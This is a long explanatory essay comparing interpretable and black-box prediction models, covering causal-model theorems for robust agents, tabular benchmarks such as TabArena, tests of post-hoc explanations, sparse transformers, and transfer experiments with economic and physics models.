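A fall in a risk model's AUC can be good news. Suppose a hospital starts giving a heart drug, which no patient was taking before, to patients with a 40% risk of a heart attack but not to those with a 10% risk. If the drug halves the risk and the two groups are the same size, the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the hospital has prevented heart attacks. An administrator who thought the fall meant the model had got worse might withdraw it.

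Checking the model's calibration doesn't solve the problem. A model is calibrated if its forecasts match how often the outcome occurs, so that half of the patients given a 50% chance of survival survive. The radiotherapy model fails this check after its introduction, because only 30% of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive instead of the forecast 50%. But the heart model fails it too, with a forecast of 40% and a result of 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model which is calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Each group either gets the same treatment as before or gets a different one that leads to the same outcome.

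This result applies when the action affects the outcome that the model predicts. A rain forecast can stay calibrated and still help people decide whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain. For treatment decisions, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some caregivers at random and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. They also recommend building models that estimate how each patient would do under each treatment.

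### What a system must know to adapt

Conditions usually change for reasons unrelated to the model. Athey imagines an algorithm trained on videos in which cats appear with pianos more often than dogs do. The algorithm learns to use pianos to identify cats, which works until videos of dogs playing pianos become popular. A technology company that refits its models every day might hardly notice the change, but lenders and hospitals may keep the same scoring model for years.

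*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines what a system must know to cope with such changes without retraining. The paper uses "agent" for any system that turns observations into a decision, including a program that classifies scans. An agent's regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible one. The paper proves that an agent whose regret stays below a bound across a large set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data.

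A causal model here is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. If the agent always chooses the best decision, we can recover the model from its choices exactly for everything that affects the payoff. If the agent has a little regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to that regret, and the recovered model may miss some weak causal links. The converse also holds, so an agent with a good causal model can work out decisions with low regret.

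The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent must cope with every "local" change to every variable in its environment, such as fixing the variable at some value or shifting it by a constant, and with every random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred. Its decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. The best decision must also depend on conditions, since an agent that should always carry an umbrella needn't know anything about the weather. The theorem also excludes rare coincidences in which a cause has no effect on the expected payoff.

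Richens and Everitt argue that telling the agent about the change makes their result stronger. Adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge that the easier task requires is also necessary for the harder one.

### Reading causes from decisions

Richens and Everitt prove the theorem by reconstructing the causal model from the agent's decisions. The opening barometer example illustrates the method. A storm follows 70% of low-pressure days and 22% of all days. The agent can't see the sky or the dial, and it should carry an umbrella when the chance of a storm is above 20%.

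An experimenter tells the agent that somebody will force the air pressure low with probability q, and will otherwise prevent any storm. If r is the chance of a storm when the pressure has been forced low, the overall chance of a storm is q × r. As the experimenter raises q from zero, an agent without regret starts to carry the umbrella when q × r reaches 0.20. If it switches at q = 0.286, r must be 0.20 / 0.286, or 0.70.

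Next the experimenter replaces the change in pressure with a push of the dial to "low". The agent switches at q = 0.91, which implies a 22% chance of a storm. It switches at the same point when the dial is pushed to "high", so the dial has no effect on storms. The experimenter can recover the whole diagram by choosing suitable mixtures and working back from the payoff to its causes, and then to their causes. An agent with some regret might switch at 0.30 instead of 0.286 in the pressure test, which would make the estimate of r 0.67.

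An agent that had learned only how often low readings and storms occur together could not switch at the right points. Similarly, in diagnosis, records of fever and influenza show how often they coincide, but not which causes the other. If a medicine then suppresses the fever, a program needs the causal direction to determine whether patients without fever are now less likely to have influenza. Richens and Everitt conclude that some problems of transfer contain a hidden problem of causal discovery, which data from the original setting can't solve without further assumptions.

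Under the theorem, a model can still survive some changes without being causal. A bank's model may go through only two or three of the possible shifts while it is in use, and the correlations it relies on may happen to hold through all of them. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned less of the causal model. Controlled tests are needed to measure how much causal knowledge helps with the shifts that occur in practice.

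### Later extensions of the theorem

Other researchers have since relaxed several of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a factory robot that moves tools around. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that is told nothing about the change and sees only its own history, so any knowledge of its surroundings must be in its memory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) recovers similar causal knowledge from agents that do well on average rather than in every case. Even perfect knowledge of this kind would not generally determine whether a patient who died under one treatment would have lived under another.

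A related theorem concerns new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can achieve goals of up to n successive steps, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They proved that its decisions determine the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most:

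√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 for goals of 50 steps and 0.03 for goals of 500. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe. But an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no such model, because its choices can be optimal even if none of these probabilities can be inferred from them.

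Richens and colleagues add that adapting to new conditions requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. To plan for any goal involving two variables, an agent needs to know how its actions change them together, but not whether one drives the other. It needs to know that only when somebody can interfere with either variable separately.

### A causal model that its user cannot read

Richens and Everitt worry that black boxes let people control systems without understanding them. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes accurately but, according to one study, has not improved understanding of how proteins fold. Their theorem leads them to suggest, more optimistically, that if such a system were robust enough, people could always extract an interpretable causal model from it.

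The alignment essay *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects to the term "world model". The theorem shows that an outsider can reconstruct the causes from an agent's decisions, but not that the agent contains a separate model of the world and consults it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their result. Researchers also use the term loosely, for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) complains.

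The more practical difficulty for a user is extracting the causal model from the agent. The experimenter in the proof needs a list of the relevant variables and the agent's decisions under many hypothetical mixtures of changes to those variables. Richens and Everitt tested their method on 1,000 artificial environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and left efficient methods for larger systems to future work.

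A system may therefore contain a causal model that its user can't read. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received some treatment, and who has to judge their risks without trial and error. A program that could do this equally well would need to have learned how the treatment affects diseases and symptoms. The doctor may not need to see that knowledge if the program only sorts patients by risk. She would need it in readable form to choose a treatment not covered by the program, or to give a patient the medical reason for a decision.

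She also cannot use the theorem to show that the program will cope with the new ward. The theorem's premise is that an agent is robust, and its conclusion is that the agent has learned the causes. If she knows only that the program was accurate in the old ward, she still has to find out whether it is robust, by testing it under changed conditions or by learning enough about how it works to predict where it will fail.

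## Benchmark comparisons: how much accuracy interpretable models give up

Rashomon set theory gives reasons to expect simple models to do well on noisy data, and researchers can test this by running simple and complex models on the same cases. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods, including black boxes, on 20 datasets of tabular records, such as loan files. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call this strong evidence against the trade-off, but point out that the study left out most other kinds of interpretable model.

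### Readable models against one another

Billa and colleagues therefore tested a wider range of readable models on 216 datasets. They count 16 methods, nine for the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome and seven for the 79 with a yes-or-no outcome, though four appear in both groups. None is a black box, so the study can help people choose among readable models but can't show how much accuracy these models give up compared with black boxes.

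For numerical outcomes, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) ranked first. Three methods formed a second group: symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data; an additive model built from small neural networks; and a regression that includes squares and products of the inputs but drops most of them. Single decision trees and plain linear regressions ranked lower. When Billa and colleagues compared the scores instead of the ranks, the difference between the EBM and symbolic regression was not statistically significant.

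For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM did slightly better than the other methods and naive Bayes, a simple probability method, did badly, but the rest had no consistent ranking. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which of two methods would do better from a dataset's features, such as its size and how unevenly its cases split between yes and no. This worked for most pairs of methods when the outcome was numerical, but hardly at all when it was yes or no. A bank that wants an interpretable model of loan default will therefore have to try several methods.

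Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but fell behind other methods as the number of cases grew, and more computing time did not help. Its formulas stayed short however much data there was. Billa and colleagues suspect that the rule for choosing among formulas penalised length too heavily for them to capture finer patterns. If they are right, keeping the formulas readable reduced accuracy on the large datasets. That would fit Shmueli's arithmetic, in which a restricted model has less of an advantage when data are plentiful.

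The results for decision trees are less favourable to Rudin, who blamed Breiman's poor opinion of simple trees partly on his method of growing them one split at a time. Billa and colleagues compared trees grown this way with trees from an algorithm that searches for the best sparse tree overall. The second algorithm's trees were much smaller, but they were slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long to train.

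Billa and colleagues call such extra computing an "interpretability tax". The EBM and the other flexible readable methods needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as the simplest ones. But each final model had at most 300 seconds on a single processor core, so the extra computing would hardly matter to a bank that refits its scorecard every month, though it could matter to a company that refits thousands of models a day.

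The study also included a limited test of distribution shift. For numerical outcomes, Billa and colleagues removed a quarter of the outcome's range from the training data, such as the most expensive houses, and tested on that quarter. For yes-or-no outcomes, they changed the proportion of positive cases by up to a factor of two. The EBM, symbolic regression and the additive neural network still ranked highest for numerical outcomes, while decision trees and the regression with squares and products fell in the ranking. A tree predicts averages of training outcomes, so it can't forecast a price above the training range, which may explain why trees fell. Because these are rankings, a method can keep first place even if its errors grow a great deal.

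### A new kind of black box

To measure how much accuracy readable models lose, an analyst needs to compare them with the most accurate black boxes available. For tables, these are now tabular foundation models. Developers train such a model once and then apply it to tables outside its training data, whereas an ordinary learning algorithm fits a new model to every table.

*Seldon TFM family* (Angebault, Atienza and colleagues, 2026) describes how a neural network can learn to make predictions by training on artificial tables. A program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, attaches a random function to each variable, and generates rows of data. It then picks some variables as inputs and one as the outcome. The network sees the outcomes for some rows and learns to predict them for the others, over a huge number of such tables. A bank can then give the trained network old loans with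 their outcomes, along with new applications, and get the forecasts in one pass without changing the network's parameters.

Every artificial table is generated from a causal diagram, but the bank gets only a forecast. Angebault and colleagues describe questions about the effects of actions as a direction for future models. The network also has no income curve or list of credit card rules to inspect. TabPFN-3.5, which the German company Prior Labs released in September 2026, has 220 million parameters, and each forecast also depends on all the old loans the bank supplies. Users can still request post-hoc explanations, and *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on the previous version, describes a way to compute SHAP scores up to 120 times faster.

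### Where readable models stand on TabArena

The most useful comparison of these networks with readable models is a public leaderboard, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025). *TabArena* examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met its quality standards. It tested most methods with their default settings and 200 random ones, and also tested combinations of several versions of the same method. The EBM's developers suggested the settings for it, so it should have had a fair chance.

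TabArena rates methods the way chess federations rate players. A method gains points by predicting better than others on the same data, and one with a 400-point lead over another should beat it about ten times for every loss. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points by definition.

*TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reported that a slower version of the model, which spends extra computation on each table, ranked first and the standard version second. Five of the seven people who wrote the original TabArena paper also contributed to TabPFN-3.5, which is a reason for some caution. But Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2 have since overtaken the standard version on the same leaderboard. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows them ahead in a full table of 99 entries published at the end of October 2026. That table also includes the EBM and linear models, which the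 TabPFN-3.5 report omits.

| Method | Rating | Possible cut in error, classification | Possible cut in error, numerical outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 9% | 3% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost), tuned and combined | 1,359 | 20% | 11% |
| EBM, tuned and combined | 1,254 | 22% | 16% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 31% | 18% |
| Linear models, tuned and combined | 988 | 32% | 39% |

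Based on their ratings, TabPFN-3.5 should beat the EBM in about 97% of comparisons, boosted trees should beat it in about 65%, and the EBM should beat a linear model in about 82%. Boosted trees, for years the usual choice for tabular data, are ensembles of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. The ratings reflect how often a method wins, but not by how much.

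The last two columns give a better idea of the size of the differences, by showing the average percentage by which a method's error would fall if its user switched, on every dataset, to the method that did best there. As a rough illustration, suppose these averages applied exactly to one dataset on loan defaults, where the EBM had an AUC of 0.850. Its error, measured as the distance from a perfect score of 1, would be 0.150. Switching to the best method would cut that error by 22%, to 0.117. For TabPFN-3.5 the cut would be only 9%, so its error would be about 0.129 and its AUC about 0.871. By the same calculation, boosted trees would have an AUC of about 0.854 and a linear model about 0.828.

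The readable EBM would therefore trail boosted trees by less than 0.005 AUC and TabPFN-3.5 by about 0.02. This fits with what Kruschel and colleagues found. An additive model loses very little accuracy compared with the black boxes most companies have used until now, but noticeably more compared with the newest ones.

The pattern is similar for numerical outcomes, but the gaps are larger. If an EBM's typical error in predicting house prices were $50,000, the averages would imply errors of about $47,000 for boosted trees, $43,000 for TabPFN-3.5 and $68,000 for a linear model. Replacing TabPFN-3.5 with the EBM would raise the error by about 16%, and replacing the EBM with a linear model would raise it by another 36%. Someone who needs an interpretable model can therefore lose more accuracy by choosing a linear model instead of an EBM than by giving up TabPFN-3.5.

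These figures are approximate for three reasons. The best method on each dataset is known only afterwards, so nobody choosing in advance could have achieved the full improvement. According to *Position* (2026), TabArena uses AUC for 30 of its 38 classification datasets and a different measure for the other eight. Percentages also exaggerate differences on datasets that are nearly solved. An error that falls from 0.003 to 0.002 counts as a one-third improvement, though few users would notice it. Jäger and colleagues found that their own model trailed a rival slightly, mostly because of two datasets, on contaminants in hazelnut spread and bankruptcies of Polish companies, where the AUC was already above 0.997.

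The averages may also hide the pattern implied by Rudin's argument, with almost no accuracy gap on noisy datasets and a large one on the others. To check this, a researcher would have to compare the EBM with the leading black boxes on each dataset and estimate how much noise the dataset contains.

### What a gap of 0.017 means to a bank

Suppose that a black box has an AUC of 0.917 on a bank's loans and an additive model has an AUC of 0.900. Of every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a borrower who repaid, the black box ranks 83 incorrectly and the additive model 100. The black box's error is therefore 17% lower, which is close to the difference of about 14% between TabPFN-3.5 and the EBM in the rough calculation for TabArena.

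Suppose 500 of the bank's 10,000 borrowers will default, and its staff have time to contact 1,000 borrowers. If they chose at random, they would reach about 50 future defaulters. If each model's scores follow a bell curve among defaulters and another of the same width among everybody else, contacting the 1,000 borrowers the model scores as riskiest would reach about 318 defaulters with the additive model and 342 with the black box.

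The bank thus catches 24 fewer defaulters in 500 by using the readable model. If reaching a defaulter in time saves $5,000 on average, this costs the bank $120,000. In return, its staff can see exactly how the model calculates every score, and their letters to refused applicants can cite factors that certainly affected the score. Whether this is worth $120,000 depends on the bank. A hospital might decide differently if the same gap meant missing 24 of 500 patients with a treatable cancer.

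A small lender might not be able to tell which of the two models was better. If it tested them on 1,000 borrowers, 50 of whom had defaulted, an AUC near 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.03, nearly twice the gap between them. Testing both models on the same borrowers makes the comparison more precise, because both are scored on the same hard cases, but a lender with so few defaults should not give up much for a difference of this size.

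### How much of a black box an explanation recovers

Someone who wants both the extra accuracy and an explanation might use the black box and explain it afterwards. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a simple test of how much information such an explanation contains. If the explanation describes how the model uses its inputs, a person should be able to reconstruct the model's outputs from it.

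Selbæk and Hammer tested SHAP and LIME along with two methods that draw one curve per input. The better known is the partial dependence plot. To find its value for an income of $40,000, an analyst sets every borrower's income to $40,000, leaves the other details unchanged, and averages the black box's scores. SHAP and LIME give numbers for one borrower at a time, so Selbæk and Hammer averaged those numbers over borrowers with similar incomes to get a curve.

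They then added up the curves to predict new cases, fitting only the overall level. Another algorithm trained on the curves might have rediscovered patterns that the explanation had left out. They compared the predictions with the black box's scores to measure how faithfully the explanation describes the model, and with the real outcomes to measure how much predictive accuracy the explanation retains.

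An explanation that adds up separate partial dependence curves can't express the effect of two facts in combination. Suppose a black box uses two facts about a borrower, a recent job loss and a large debt. The two are unrelated, and each applies to half the borrowers. The model gives a risk of 50% to people with both and 10% to everybody else. Each curve averages 30% for people with the problem and 10% for those without it. Adding the curves around the overall average of 20% gives a risk of 40% for people with both problems, 20% for people with one, and zero for people with neither. Every rebuilt score is wrong by 10 percentage points, and together they account for only two-thirds of the variation in the black box's scores. The remaining third comes from the combination of job loss and debt.

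Selbæk and Hammer proved that when the inputs are independent, as in this example, no other sum of one-input curves can do better than partial dependence. The inputs in real records are usually related, so this guarantee usually doesn't hold. Across 13 real and nine artificial datasets, partial dependence did slightly better than SHAP when the inputs were independent, and SHAP did best on real data with related inputs.

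SHAP's advantage probably comes from averaging over real borrowers. People with low incomes also tend to have smaller savings, and the average SHAP score at a low income can reflect the smaller savings too. This helps reproduce the model's scores, but it could mislead an analyst who reads the curve as the contribution of income alone. A partial dependence plot avoids that problem, but it relies on the black box's predictions for combinations that may never occur, such as a very low income with a very large mortgage.

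Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations by known amounts to test whether six existing quality measures could detect the damage. One well-known measure failed to detect a scrambled explanation. Measures that reward an explanation for concentrating on a few inputs gave the damaged version a higher score than the original. A company that chose its explanation software by such a score could end up with short but incorrect explanations.

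An additive model avoids this loss because its score is exactly the sum of its curves. If a bank's staff will only look at one curve per input, the bank has a good reason to fit those curves directly to its loan records. It then knows how much accuracy it has given up. If it instead uses a black box with a post-hoc explanation, it keeps the accuracy but has to measure how much of the model the explanation misses.

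### Images and language

Short models are possible for loan data because each column already means something to a person. An additive model for photographs would have to score the brightness of each pixel separately, and if a cat moved slightly to the left, each score would apply to a different part of the cat. The useful patterns are combinations of many pixels, such as an ear or a patch of fur, which neural networks learn for themselves. Language poses the same problem because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. This helps explain why no short, readable model competes with a large neural network on images or text.

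Researchers have therefore tried to make the networks themselves easier to read. Each unit in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, normally connects to a great many others, which makes the network's workings hard to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which almost all the connections had a weight of zero, leaving each unit with only a few. They then removed everything that a model didn't need for a particular task, such as closing quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining network was often small enough for a person to follow step by step.

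For a network of a given size, setting more connections to zero made the remaining parts easier to understand but made the model worse at predicting text. Making the network larger while keeping it sparse improved this tradeoff. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero connections, which is tiny for a language model, and the parts they could read covered simple, hand-picked tasks. The experiments show that training can make a model more readable if some capability is given up, but they haven't yet produced a readable substitute for a leading language model.

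Many language models also write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. This text is much easier to read than the network's connections, and it affects the answer because the model uses what it has already written to produce the next words. But it may be an incomplete explanation, since nothing guarantees that a model rewarded only for correct answers will mention everything that influenced them. A reader can check part of the reasoning by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes, but this shows only how the answer depends on the text, not what else inside the network produced it.

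### What the scores leave out

Benchmarks like TabArena test a model on cases that resemble its training data. Erickson and colleagues included only datasets that could appropriately be split at random into training and test cases, and left changing conditions for later. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, includes datasets in which the test cases come from a later period or from a group the model has not seen, such as a new hospital. On those datasets, carefully tuned and combined ordinary neural networks still did better than TabPFN-3.5, though Jäger and colleagues attribute part of this to the size of the tables. Cheng and colleagues' BeyondArena rankings include linear models but no EBM, so we can't tell from them whether a good additive model loses more or less accuracy than a black box when conditions change.

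The benchmarks also rest on the assumption that a model's form makes it interpretable. Billa and colleagues included nearest neighbours, which predicts a borrower's outcome from those of the most similar past borrowers. The procedure is easy to understand, but the model is the entire table of records, and it contains no general account of who defaults. When they measured readability, they counted the non-zero weights in a linear model or the nodes in a tree. They acknowledge that such counts can't be used to compare a tree with a formula, and they did not ask people to use any of the models.

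The EBM's score on TabArena raises a similar question, because the best entry is a weighted combination of several EBMs with different settings. The combination can still be written as a single additive model for numerical outcomes, but only approximately if the user averages predicted probabilities. An EBM can also include terms for pairs of inputs, and each of these needs a two-dimensional chart instead of a curve. A user who chooses one tuned EBM instead of the combination may still have a hundred curves to look at. She loses little accuracy, since the possible cut in error across all 51 datasets rises only from 20.6% to 21.2%.

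Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their test measures how much information an explanation contains, not how much a person understands. To measure understanding, researchers have to give people the explanation and ask them to predict what the model will do. An additive model with a hundred curves would get a perfect score on the automated test, but a loan officer with ten minutes for each application might do much worse at predicting its output.

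## Controlled tests: what happens when a model meets new conditions

TabArena's scores can't show whether an explanation helps when conditions change. Some economists prefer models built on theory because they believe these hold more widely. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) argues that a model that predicts imperfectly in many settings can be more useful than one that is very accurate in a single setting, because it lets people use data from one place to make decisions in another. She and four co-authors had already tested whether economic models transfer to new settings better than black boxes do.

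### What a gamble is worth

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, used data from experiments in which people named the guaranteed sum they considered as good as a lottery. Someone offered an even chance of $10 or nothing might say $3. The data covered 44 groups of people, or subject pools, from 14 earlier papers, averaging about 2,750 answers per pool. Each method predicted the sum from the lottery's two prizes and their probabilities.

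Two of the methods were economic theories. Expected utility theory supposes that people attach a value, or utility, to each sum of money, and weight these utilities by the probabilities. Cumulative prospect theory also allows people to treat losses differently from gains and to misjudge probabilities. If a lottery pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise, prospect theory gives it a utility of:

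w(p) × v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) × v(z₂)

Here v is the utility of a sum of money and w(p) is the weight that a person gives to the probability p. Four numbers, estimated from the data, determine the shapes of v and w. The other two methods, a random forest and kernel regression, were black boxes. Kernel regression relies most on people's answers to similar lotteries.

When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested the methods on the same pool, the black boxes beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools, but not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% higher than the forest's, and expected utility theory's was 21% higher.

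They then fitted each method to one pool and tested it on another, for every pair of pools. Some pools are harder to predict than others, so they divided each error by the best that any method could do with the new pool's own data:

normalised transfer error = (error in the new pool after fitting to the old pool) / (lowest error in the new pool of any method fitted to the new pool)

A value of 2 means the transferred model's errors are twice as large as the best achievable ones. The table gives the 5th and 95th percentiles across all pairs. The last column shows each method's error divided by the error of the same method refitted to the new pool.

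| Method | Error in dollars | Normalised transfer error | Error relative to refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The black boxes did about as well as the theories in the easiest transfers and far worse in the hardest. The forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of pairs, though rarely by a wide margin, and in the worst case its error was almost 33 times as large as prospect theory's. Expected utility theory was the least accurate of the four within a pool but had the narrowest range of normalised error. Someone who needs to avoid a very large error when using a model in a new place would have reason to choose it.

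### Why the gap depends on the lotteries

Andrews and colleagues found evidence against a natural explanation for the difference between the methods, that the black boxes are so flexible that they fit the peculiarities of one group of people. They repeated the test on 30 pools that came from a single study, each from a different country. People in 29 of the countries valued the same 27 lotteries, and people in the other valued 23 of them. On these pools, the ranges of error in dollars were indistinguishable across methods. The normalised errors still differed, but less than before.

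When every country gets the same lotteries, any of the methods can do well by matching the average answer to each lottery in the training country. If people elsewhere value the lotteries differently, every method is wrong by about the same amount. A method has to extrapolate to predict answers to new lotteries, so the form of its equation matters there.

Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with an even chance of $10 or nothing, which people in the training pool value at $3. Expected utility theory can fit this value by adjusting one number, the person's risk aversion. A decision tree can fit it by predicting $3 for every lottery. If people in another pool value the same lottery at $4, both methods are wrong by $1. But suppose a new lottery pays $20 with 10% probability and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The theory, with the same risk aversion, predicts a little under $11. The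 tree still predicts $3, although the lottery can't pay less than $10.

To check this explanation, Andrews and colleagues tried to predict the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's error using only the lotteries, not people's answers. A second random forest did this well, reducing the squared error by 70% compared with always guessing the same ratio. Because that forest was too opaque to show how it made its predictions, they also fitted a tree with a single split, which was less accurate but easy to interpret. The tree split on whether the larger prize varied among the training lotteries. When the training pool was one of the three in which it never varied, the tree predicted that the forest's error would be 5.47 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.43 times otherwise.

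Those three pools account for 129 of the 1,892 pairs, or about 7%. This is more than the 5% of pairs above the 95th percentile, so training data in which the prizes never changed may account for a large part of the black boxes' worst results. An analyst could spot that problem in advance and collect more varied data. When Andrews and colleagues trained on three pools at a time instead of one, the gap between the methods narrowed, but the theories still did better.

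The experiment is therefore good evidence that a theory helps with unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't compare causal models with non-causal ones. The experimenters chose the lotteries, and nobody's answer could change the prizes, so the black boxes and the theories all estimated how a lottery affects the value people put on it. The theories did better because they related one lottery to another in roughly the right way.

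### When using only causes does not help

Another common claim is that a model will predict better in new settings if it uses only inputs that cause the outcome. For example, seeing a specialist may predict a worse outcome at one hospital because of how that hospital refers patients, and another hospital may refer them differently. Age should affect the heart in much the same way at both.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this claim on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had data from several domains (distinct populations or settings), so they could train a model in one domain and test it in another. For each task, they made a strict list of inputs that cause the outcome and a longer list that added arguable causes. They then compared models restricted to the inputs on each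 list with models that used every input.

Nastl and Hardt found that the models with all the inputs were more accurate in every task, in the original domain and in the new one. Models restricted to causes didn't lose less accuracy when they were moved to the new domain. Suppose a model with all the inputs falls from 85% to 77% accuracy. On these results, a causal model that started at 81% would typically lose at least 8 points too, although it might have been expected to stay near 81%.

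More elaborate causal methods did not help either. Nastl and Hardt tried recent machine learning methods that use causal ideas to cope with new domains, and these did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal inputs. Algorithms that search the data for causes either failed to run or chose inputs that performed no better than the hand-picked ones. The results also held when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in deciding which inputs were causes.

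Leaving out non-causal inputs can make a model's predictions less accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model predicts people's yearly income. Differences in schooling produce a standard deviation of $10,000 in income, and unrecorded causes, such as luck, produce another $10,000. A model that uses only schooling then has a typical error of $10,000. A second model also uses each person's spending, which results from income and equals it plus a random gap with a standard deviation of $10,000. Because spending partly reflects the unrecorded causes, the typical error falls to about $7,100.

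In a new region, people might spend $5,000 more at the same income. The model that uses spending would then have a typical error of $7,500, compared with $10,000 for the model that uses only schooling. The schooling model would do better only if the regional difference exceeded about $14,000. A non-causal input can therefore be worth keeping even when its relation to the outcome is somewhat unstable.

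This explains only half of what Nastl and Hardt found. The schooling model in the example loses no accuracy when applied elsewhere, whereas their causal models lost as much accuracy as the others. The relation between the causes and the outcome may also have changed. For example, a year of schooling may add more to income in one region than in another.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), a reply to Nastl and Hardt, reports that several of their causal inputs had unstable relations with the outcome, while some non-causal inputs had stable ones. It suggests that Nastl and Hardt should have checked for stability before choosing the inputs. On this reading, the experiment shows that the assumptions behind causal generalisation did not hold in these data, but not what would happen if they did.

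*When Shift Happens* (2025) uses confounding to explain why ordinary methods can do better than specialized ones when conditions change. Confounding occurs when an unrecorded factor affects both the inputs and the outcome. If talented people stay at school longer in one region but not in another, the link between schooling and income will differ between the regions even if schooling has the same effect in both. On artificial data, as on real tables, ordinary methods kept more of the achievable accuracy under shift than methods designed to cope with it.

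These replies defend the theory better than the practice. An analyst who must check whether each cause has a stable relation with the outcome is choosing inputs for their stability, and could apply the same check to inputs that aren't causes. But a list of causes also contains much less information than a causal model. The theorem of Richens and Everitt concerns an agent that knows what has changed and copes with a very wide range of changes, while the models in these experiments had no information about what differed in the new domain. Nastl and Hardt advise practitioners who want a model to generalise to train the best one they can on all the available inputs. Their results support that advice for forecasts in a broadly similar population.

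### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

A model can also be given a new task in a familiar setting. The history of astronomy suggests why an explanation might help. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained those ellipses with a law of gravity, which people could also use for problems that Kepler's geometry did not cover.

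In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would take the same step. They simulated planets orbiting suns in ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each position from the earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

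The researchers devised a test, called an inductive bias probe, to find out whether the network had also learned Newton's mechanics. An inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to prefer some rules over others when many rules fit the same few examples. Someone who knows Newton's laws will generalise from a few observations of a planet differently from someone who knows only the shapes of orbits.

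The researcher first specifies the state that a model should rely on if it has learned the law. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. She then creates many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. Vafa and colleagues created 100, each using a different weighted sum of those quantities. For each task, the researcher retrains a copy of the network on a few examples, which is called fine-tuning, and records its answers for other orbits.

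The researcher then compares these answers across all the tasks. A network that relies on the state should give similar answers in task after task for two orbits in nearly the same state, and often different answers for two orbits in very different states. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave the same tasks to an "oracle", a model that received the true state directly. Their network did poorly next to the oracle, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

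They also tried a more direct test. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The masses are m₁ and m₂, the distance is r, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the force on planets in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true forces as examples. Its predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula that matched its predictions in each of five samples. The five formulas were all different, and none was Newton's. One depended on a single mass and did not include distance. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions found the correct law every time.

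Symbolic regression will return a formula for almost any set of numbers, so the five strange formulas may only describe the network's errors and need not correspond to anything inside it. The poor force predictions and the probe results are better evidence that the network had not learned a general law.

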